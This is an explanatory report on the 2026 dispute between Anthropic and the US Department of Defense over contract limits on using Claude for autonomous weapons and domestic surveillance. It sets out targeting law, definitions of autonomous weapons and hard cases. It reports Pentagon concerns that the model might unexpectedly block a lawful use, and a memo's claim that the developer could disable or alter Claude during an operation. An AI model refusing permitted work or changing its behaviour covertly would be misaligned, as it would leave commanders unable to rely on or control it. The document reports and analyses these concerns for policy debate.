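# Who Should Decide Whether AI May Select and Engage Targets: Developers' Limits and Military Commanders' Judgement

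## How a strike is decided, and the 2026 dispute over Claude

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations and draw up lists of targets. Much of this software comes from commercial companies that built it for offices and programmers, and some of those companies forbid certain military uses in their contracts. In 2026 such prohibitions led to a public dispute between Anthropic, an AI company, and the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Anthropic refused to let the government use its model, Claude, to run weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved, or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier has no standing to add further limits.

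The dispute was over who should decide whether a machine may select and engage a target, meaning choose a particular object or person to attack and then use force against it. The decision could lie with the commander, the officer who has legal authority to order the attack and is accountable for it, or with the developer, the company that trains and supplies the model. Alternatively, national laws or treaties could set the rule for both.

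### From finding a target to assessing the damage

Military staffs plan some strikes weeks ahead and others in minutes, against something that has just appeared and will soon be gone. The work is much the same in both cases. Suppose a truck that may carry a missile launcher is parked beside a block of flats.

Intelligence analysts find a potential target by reviewing drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls and reports from people on the ground. Somebody has already decided where to point the sensors, so a truck that nobody looks for is never considered for a strike. The intelligence staff is responsible for this work, under an officer who reports to the commander.

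The analysts must then show that the truck is what they think it is, because a crane lorry looks much like a launcher from above. US forces require "positive identification", meaning a reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target, and they check its position against a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship and similar sites. Although the analysts vouch for the identification, the commander is accountable for relying on it and so has to ask how strong the evidence for it is.

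Specialists in weapon effects then pick a munition and estimate how far the blast will reach and how many civilians it is likely to kill or injure. A military lawyer reads the file and advises on whether the attack would be lawful. The specialists and the lawyer are responsible for the quality of their advice, but they cannot approve the strike. If the casualty estimate exceeds the threshold headquarters has set for the operation, the decision goes to a more senior officer, and sometimes to the secretary of defense or the president.

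The commander approves the strike. Higher headquarters issues the rules of engagement, which set out which officers may approve which kinds of target. An officer who approves an unlawful attack can face a court martial. Under international law, commanders are also responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did nothing to prevent or punish them.

The crew carrying out the attack checks that the truck is still there and that nothing has changed around it. If children have come out to play beside it, the crew must hold fire and report back. Crew members answer for their own conduct and must refuse an order that is plainly criminal. Analysts then compare pictures from before and after the strike to assess whether the launcher was destroyed and whether civilians died. The commander uses their findings to decide whether to strike again and whether to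 order an inquiry.

A machine can take over part of this sequence. Software that finds one truck in ten thousand images also narrows the commander's choice of targets, although an officer still gives the order.

### The three rules a commander must apply

The law of armed conflict, the international rules on the conduct of war, requires anyone who orders an attack to follow three principles. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts the three principles as binding on its forces.

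Distinction allows attacks only on enemy fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. The launcher is a military objective, but the flats are not unless the enemy is using them for military purposes. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are.

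Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. The need to stop a launcher from firing on a city may justify a risk to the people in the flats that would be excessive if the launcher were broken down and out of missiles. Competent officers can honestly differ over the cases in between. Courts and inquiries judge a commander by what a reasonable officer would have concluded from the information available at the time.

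The rule of precautions applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who order it. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that will best spare civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be what they thought. In this case, the staff might wait until the truck drives out of town.

These tests require different kinds of thinking. Telling a launcher from a crane requires recognition, and engineers can score a machine on it using pictures whose contents they know. Nobody has a set of correct answers for proportionality, because the officer is weighing things that have no common unit.

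### How a language model gets into a targeting system

Claude is a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers. It is first trained on an enormous quantity of text, split into fragments that are often shorter than a word. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and after each round of predictions the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Further training, on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, makes it follow instructions. The model generates its reply one fragment at a time. Unless someone supplies documents or a search tool, it has no source to check, and a false reply can be as fluent as a true one, which is one reason to doubt that such models are fit to choose targets.

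With tools, a model can also run searches, write and execute code, and send commands to other programs. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026), issued in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, records as undisputed that Claude with tools can carry out tasks without continuing direction from a user. The same model can therefore summarise a report or take part in an attack, depending on what the software around it permits. A developer that welcomes one use and objects to the other cannot easily separate them by selling a different product, so it has to write the restriction into the contract.

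The surrounding software in this case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017 to label objects in drone footage with software. Google worked on that programme but announced in 2018, after protests by its employees, that it would not renew its contract. Maven now combines feeds from many sensors and intelligence sources on shared screens, where staff can examine a detection, treat it as a possible target and match it with a weapon. It is a decision-support system that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people and does not itself release a weapon.

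Claude reached this system through other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report, traces the route to 2013, when US intelligence agencies began a partnership with Amazon that led to classified data centres on Amazon's cloud. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 Palantir joined the two companies to offer Claude on the systems it runs for military and spy agencies. Under such an arrangement, Anthropic hands over a finished copy of the model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it in operations. The partner's software then passes the analyst's question and the relevant material to the model and shows the reply, but Anthropic sees neither the question nor the reply.

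The Next Web (2026), citing CNBC, described Claude in early March as one of the main tools in Maven, which military operators in the Middle East were using to manage data for operations in Iran. xAI's Grok ran inside Maven during the same war. In a court filing that became public in June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes.

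### From partnership to ultimatum

Lin's order gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the two sides agree on most of the facts in it. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

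Anthropic's usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with its model, applied throughout. By January 2026 the version for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon vetted Claude, bought it and deployed it across its systems with both limits in force. Nothing in the Pentagon's own records before 2 March 2026 identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk.

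The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language on these two points from 4 December until 4 March.

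While they were negotiating, the Pentagon made its demand a general rule. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy, one of three memoranda that day according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. The strategy commits the department to models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth gave the department's head of acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, whatever the developer's record with the Pentagon.

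Other passages in the memorandum show how much the clause might come to cover. One of its seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). The memorandum also tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want of it. A developer reading these passages in January 2026 had reason to expect its model to be used closer to the attack itself, though neither passage orders anyone to build a weapon that attacks without human involvement.

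Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on weapons by telling Michael that, judging by its training and testing, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. In an email of 15 January he said the proposals were based on knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail, and that he did not wish to second-guess how the department conducted operations. The company also believed, as a matter of principle, that giving up limits it considered essential would betray its founders' purpose in setting it up. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

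In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior Pentagon official objected that the two forbidden categories had wide grey areas, and that the department could not work if it had to negotiate individual uses with a company or if Claude unexpectedly blocked one. Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Yet Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance. If so, the two sides largely agreed on what Claude would actually do in 2026, and their main disagreement was over who could rule out these uses.

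### Two disputed conversations

Officials supported their case with two episodes, and Anthropic denies their account of both. On 3 January, US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal later reported, according to Scientific American, that the forces had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. The senior official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied the company might disapprove because people had been shot. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in particular operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

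The court record does little to support the official reading. Michael said in a sworn declaration to the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a remark to a software supplier, had questioned the use of the technology in an operation. The documents do not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had assured it that Anthropic had no objection.

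The other episode concerned a hypothetical missile attack. A defence official told the Washington Post that Michael had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that it had agreed to missile defence as a use. Michael said in his declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had similarly expected the Pentagon to telephone in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

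No transcript has confirmed what the participants said, but the missile question shows a weakness in contractual limits. If exceptions need the developer's consent, an attack may leave no time to get it. An exception agreed beforehand avoids this delay, and Anthropic says it had granted one for missile defence. But the parties can write such exceptions only for situations they have thought of.

### The deadline and the orders of 27 February

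Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, and he did not suggest that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. He also said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

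Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable to power them and the safeguards for deploying them do not exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted the offer. The limit on weapons is therefore provisional, and better models and safeguards could remove it. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values, so that objection would stand however much the technology improved.

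Amodei also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. Those two views are compatible, because a supplier can be both indispensable and distrusted, and depending on it makes the distrust more worrying. But the Pentagon could not carry out both threats, since it could not remove Claude from its systems and also commandeer it for use in them.

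At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He wrote that it was for the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints to decide how the military fights. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that he was designating it a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

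Civilian agencies that had not been negotiating over weapons acted at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. Other agencies followed within days, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### The designation and the slow removal of Claude

Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk the next week, on 3 March. In US procurement law, a supply chain risk is the danger that someone will sabotage or manipulate technology that the government buys, and finding such a risk lets an agency exclude the supplier. Michael had made the case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk rose during the negotiations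 when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter affected them only where they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the Pentagon, and said that the company would go to court.

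That same morning Michael had sent Amodei new language for the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's two-day-old memorandum, which described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. An official may keep bargaining with a firm he has just penalised, but the penalty then looks more like pressure for better terms than protection against a saboteur, and signing the contract would not have made the model any harder to tamper with. Michael would probably answer, as he argued in the memorandum, that the danger came from the company's attitude, and that an agreement might have shown that the attitude had improved.

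Hegseth had used two statutes. One was at issue before Lin, and the other appears in an order from the federal appeals court in Washington, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic sued over each on 9 March, and the rulings conflict. Lin ruled for the company in August, but the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

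On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which US forces were then using in the war with Iran. On 17 March Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted Stanley's estimate that even starting the change would take more than a month. Other parts of the government stayed in contact with Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and gave government partners access to it. Amodei also discussed collaboration on the model with the White House.

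The 180 days ran out on 1 September with the work unfinished. Nine days later Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had changed over "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that, whatever one thought of the quarrel with Anthropic, depending on a single model had been a mistake, since any developer might fall behind. In the autumn the Pentagon stated that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC News Mundo report from early October, adds that other companies' models had taken over the intelligence analysis that Claude used to do there.

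## What it means for a machine to select and engage a target

Sources differ in how they describe the limit on weapons that Anthropic refused to drop. In its September ruling for the Pentagon, the federal appeals court in Washington called it a prohibition on "lethal autonomous warfare". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes it as a safeguard against using the models in "fully autonomous weapons systems". The court's phrase could cover a planning program that contributes to many deaths but is not a weapon, while the second could cover a naval gun that shoots down missiles and seldom kills anyone. Most official definitions are based instead on whether a machine can "select and engage" targets without a person.

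### Three decisions in one attack

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. It does not define "engage", but its glossary defines "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Engaging a target therefore means using force against it. The force need not be lethal or even physical, since the directive also covers non-kinetic attacks, such as jamming a radar.

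Selecting a target involves more than detecting it. If software draws a box around the truck beside the block of flats in a drone image and labels it "probable launcher", it has detected an object and proposed an identity for it. Selection happens when a person or a program decides to attack that truck, and engagement happens when the missile leaves the aircraft.

Before a target is selected or engaged, somebody has usually decided what kind of thing to attack, for instance any missile launcher in one district during one night. An attack therefore involves three decisions: the class of targets, the individual target and the release of the weapon. "No human involvement" could refer to any of them, and the scope of a ban depends on which. A ban that applied only when a machine made all three decisions would cover almost nothing, because even a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine has decided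 to attack vehicles on that road. If the ban applied as soon as a machine controlled the release, it would cover weapons that few people object to. The Pentagon draws its line at the choice of the individual target, so its Directive lets a weapon time its own shot at a target that an operator has selected and still counts it as semi-autonomous.

Drawing that line requires distinguishing a group of targets from a class of targets. Under the Directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", and an operator who picks the formation has selected the tanks in it. A particular model of tank is only a class, so when an officer sends a weapon against any T-72 in a valley, the weapon selects the tank.

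Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, describes an intermediate case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The drones would now have to search for individual tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation. The Directive does not settle whether the officer's original choice still covers those tanks.

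### Four definitions

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. The definitions overlap because the first depends on a weapon's capabilities and the second on its users' intentions. A drone that could pick its own targets, but that its users have set to wait for approval, fits both. The Directive uses intention to decide which weapons need senior approval. A weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously.

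Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, pointed out that the Directive's 2023 text drops the word "human", which came before "operator" in the 2012 version. For most weapons the change has no effect, because the new text defines an operator as a person. That definition could matter more with language models. If one program proposed a target and a second approved it, no operator would have selected the target, and the weapon would be autonomous. The 2023 wording was in force throughout the negotiations with Anthropic. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

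The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words as the Pentagon in its definition. The ICRC (2026) adds that, after activation, inputs from the surroundings and "generalized target profiles" trigger the strike. A profile might be a radar signal, a heat pattern or the shape of a vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence or killing anyone, and even if it has an off switch. The broad definition suits the ICRC's aim of strengthening the law of armed conflict, since a commander who does not know what a weapon will strike can hardly verify the target or weigh the harm to people nearby.

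China's definition was far narrower. In April 2018 it submitted a paper to United Nations talks which, according to Lawfare, described an autonomous weapon as lethal, free of human intervention and control throughout its task, impossible to stop once started, and indiscriminate in its effects. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on a discussion forum, gives the fifth condition, that the device can learn by itself through contact with its environment. A weapon that can be switched off, or that can tell a tank from a bus, falls outside this definition. A few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation called for a ban. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so signatories to a ban in these terms would give up very little. In 2022 China used much the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which implies that others are acceptable.

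Britain's older definition, set out in military doctrine in 2011 and again in 2017, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand higher-level intent and direction, and choose its own course of action to bring about the desired result. No missile or mine came close to meeting this definition, which made it easy for ministers to say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. In 2018 a House of Lords committee objected that the definition differed from those used by most other governments.

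Language models have made the British definition look odd in a new way. A model with tools can take an order such as "stop tonight's launches against the city", break it into steps and carry them out. People dispute whether that amounts to understanding, but it comes closer to the British test than a simple radar-seeking drone does, and the drone is autonomous under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions.

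Governments have an interest in where the boundary falls because many of them already own highly automated weapons. The Russian Federation (2018) argued that such existing systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) recommended that states identify the characteristics of these weapons instead of negotiating a definition. States still have not agreed on a definition, so if a developer and an armed force sign a contract that bans "autonomous weapons" without defining them, they have no settled meaning to rely on.

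### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss these weapons often skip the definitions and instead say whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can watch the system and stop an attack, and a person out of the loop can do neither once the system is running. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

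The terms are widely used but unofficial. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the Directive's 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The revised Directive does not use the phrase either, and it does not ban autonomous weapons.

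The metaphor of a human "in the loop" is misleading because it suggests a single decision. A soldier with a fire-and-forget missile picks a tank and fires, and the missile then homes in by itself and cannot be called back. The soldier is in the loop for the selection and the release, but not afterwards. Now suppose software searches hours of drone video, finds a truck and shows it to an operator, who presses a button to fire. The operator is in the loop at the release, but the software picked the truck out of everything the drone filmed. Under the Directive, the operator has still selected the target, provided that the operator keeps control over that decision, because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets and point them out.

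An operator's role can also change without any change to the drone's hardware. Just Security notes that the US arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which would put the operator in the loop. With the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, the operator's role may instead have been reduced. Its maker, STM, states that an operator carries out its precision strikes. But a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Kargu-2s in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. Taking either drone apart could show an inspector what it is able to do, but not which decisions its users had left to it.

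### Seven hard cases

A landmine is about the simplest machine that selects its own target. The soldier who lays it chooses the place, and a pressure plate or magnetic sensor sets it off, perhaps years later. An ordinary mine fits the ICRC's definition and meets four of China's five conditions; it fails only the fifth, because it can't learn. Directive 3000.09, however, excludes mines by name.

A warship's close-in gun finds incoming missiles by radar and fires on them within seconds, while a sailor watches and can switch it off. The Directive does not mention such guns, but they fit its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. They are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need because they fire at objects to defend a crewed ship from sudden attack.

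A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode does something similar at much longer range. The crew sets the mode, and the battery classifies whatever its radar tracks and launches at anything it identifies as a threat, unless the crew intervenes. Some of the objects it tracks may be piloted aircraft.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and the class of target. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The word "arguably" seems unnecessary unless the operators already know which radars are there, because a general class of targets is not a specific target group.

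A drone that locks on to a target after jamming has cut its radio link may or may not have selected that target itself. If the operator marked a truck before the link failed, the drone is pursuing a target that a person selected, as early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do. If the drone had no target yet and searches for any similar truck, it is selecting its own. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed not to select their own targets after losing communications. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 Directive omits this rule, but a weapon would not count as semi-autonomous if its users intended it to select its own targets after losing contact.

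In a missile-defence case like the one Michael reportedly put to Amodei, an officer might order an interceptor launched against a particular incoming missile, and the interceptor would then find and hit the warhead by itself. The system would be semi-autonomous because a person had selected the missile. If a computer ordered the launch because there was no time to ask a person, the system would be autonomous, even though its target would be uncrewed.

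Suppose a language model reads intelligence reports, ranks 200 sites and gives the list to an officer, who approves it as a whole. Every site then counts as selected by a person, even if nobody looked at the evidence for it.

If a contract banned "fully autonomous weapons" or "lethal autonomous warfare" and defined neither, the cases would come out roughly like this:

| Case | What or who picks the individual target | Directive 3000.09 | Fits the ICRC definition? | Breaches a ban on "fully autonomous weapons"? | Breaches a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare"? |
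|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | The trigger | Excluded | Yes | Yes on a literal reading | Arguable |
| Ship's close-in gun | The gun | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | Only if the sailor's power to stop it does not count | Probably not against missiles |
| Patriot in automatic mode | The battery | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes | Only if the crew's power to stop it does not count | Possibly, against crewed aircraft |
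| Loitering anti-radar munition | The munition | Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people are at the radar |
| Jammed drone, target already marked | The operator | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No |
| Jammed drone, no target marked | The drone | Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people are in or near the target |
| Interceptor that an officer launches | The officer | Semi-autonomous | No | No | No |
| Language model's list, approved in bulk | The model proposes, the officer approves | Outside, as not a weapon system | No | No | Arguable |

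### Where a developer and a commander could disagree

The word "fully" causes much of the uncertainty, because the Pentagon has no category of fully autonomous weapons. A commander can say that a Patriot battery in automatic mode is not fully autonomous, since the crew can stop it. A developer can reply that stopping an attack is different from choosing the target, and that the battery will fire if everyone in the cabin does nothing. If the word is just "autonomous," the developer's reading matches the Directive, which includes supervised weapons. The commander's argument depends entirely on whether a person can stop the weapon, which is one of the conditions in China's 2018 paper.

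The word "lethal" raises a different problem, because a weapon aimed at equipment can still kill people. The Harpy aims at a radar, but radars have crews, and the truck in the earlier example is next to people's homes. A commander may classify a weapon by what it aims at, but a developer that fears the model will make mistakes has more reason to ask who would be nearby when it does.

"Warfare" is the vaguest of the terms, and the Pentagon's usage has made it vaguer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department is creating a command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, and intends to have it operating by October 2027. The officials in charge describe its mission as leading in "autonomous warfare" by building affordable "unmanned capabilities", a phrase that includes drones a pilot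 steers by radio. If "lethal autonomous warfare" had that meaning in a contract, the developer could object to almost any work on armed drones. Amodei's stated reason for the limit, that Claude is not reliable enough to take over lethal decisions, would not justify a limit that broad.

The appeals court gave a more usable description. It wrote that Claude could be deployed to identify an object as a military target on its own, determine that the criteria for an attack are met, and launch the strike. Under this description, people may still choose the class of targets by writing the criteria, but the model picks the individual target and releases the weapon. A contract that named those last two decisions would settle more of the cases in the table than either of the current phrases. The parties would still have to specify whether it matters that a person can abort the strike, and whether approving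 a list of targets counts as approving each one.

Even with better wording, people would still disagree about the facts. Russia has used its V2U drone since February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous munition, and Just Security reports that it can find and strike a target without an operator. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with such end-to-end autonomy, and that the V2U comes closest. They later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. If specialists cannot describe one well-known drone consistently, a developer without access to a classified weapon is unlikely to do better.

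### Why a model that only ranks targets is not an autonomous weapon

A decision-support system can do most of the intellectual work of an attack and still fall outside these definitions. If an officer must approve the targets, the software does not formally select them. It also releases no weapons, and Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. The Directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, where the term covers weapons together with the related equipment and people they need to be self-sufficient. It would be hard to argue that targeting software such as Maven is related equipment for a missile that works well without it.

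The boundary is somewhat arbitrary. If software inside a drone finds possible targets and shows them to the operator, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and the Directive's rules on design and testing apply to it. Those rules do not apply to a program that does the same work on a staff officer's screen and passes the coordinates to the same drone, though the program may influence far more attacks than any one drone. In March 2026, according to CSIS, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal programme of record and, in effect, central to the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services.

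Bondar and Mande think the definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or in the software that commands one. They add that this would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, but that description is broader than their definition. A model that ranks targets for an officer cannot engage anything without further human intervention, so the definition excludes it, even though its rankings can lead to someone's death.

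"Capable" is also an awkward test for a general-purpose model, because the model's abilities depend on its tools. Taken literally, the test would cover every copy of Claude if it counted the tools a copy could have, but hardly any if it counted only the tools a copy already has. A test of the whole system, including its tools and permissions, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to repeat it each time the software changed.

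Companies already sell systems close to the boundary. Scale AI, a US firm, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans and carries out multi-step actions and proposes courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, such AI does not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. An agent of this kind might move a drone into position, request new satellite pictures of the truck and draft the strike order, leaving the officer only to approve it.

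That approval is a setting in the software around the model. If the software sent the targets straight to the launchers instead, the unchanged model would be part of an autonomous weapon system. Anthropic cannot see how Claude is used on classified networks, so it would not know about the switch.

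## How much human judgement existing rules require

A US commander could not change that setting alone. Under Directive 3000.09, the officers who run US operations around the world may not use a weapon autonomously, or modify it to operate that way, without specific approval, unless one of a few exemptions applies. Two civilian under secretaries and the military's second-highest officer give that approval, so Pentagon policy already takes part of the decision away from the commander in the field. They must check, among other things, that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments, along with campaigners, want a stricter standard of "meaningful human control".

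### What the Directive demands of a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement. It does not define "appropriate". A US government paper of August 2018 called the word flexible and said that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon. An officer might need to look at each strike in a town, but at sea might only need to decide when to switch on a ship's missile defences.

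The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing paper for members of Congress, explains that human judgement in this sense means people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it manually. The Directive therefore does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons.

The testing requirements are more specific. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must check that the safety features still work. A weapon built on a commercial language model would need these checks often, because developers release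 new versions every few months.

Engineers must also minimise failures, but the Directive defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It expressly rejects the lowest possible risk as the aim, since a weapon that never fired would achieve it. It gives no figure for what is acceptable, so two officials could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

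The weapon's controls must also show operators which actions they need to take and which the machine will take, and give them a clear way to switch functions on and off. Each armed service must certify that its operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement, and must keep its training up to date so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits under realistic conditions.

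### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

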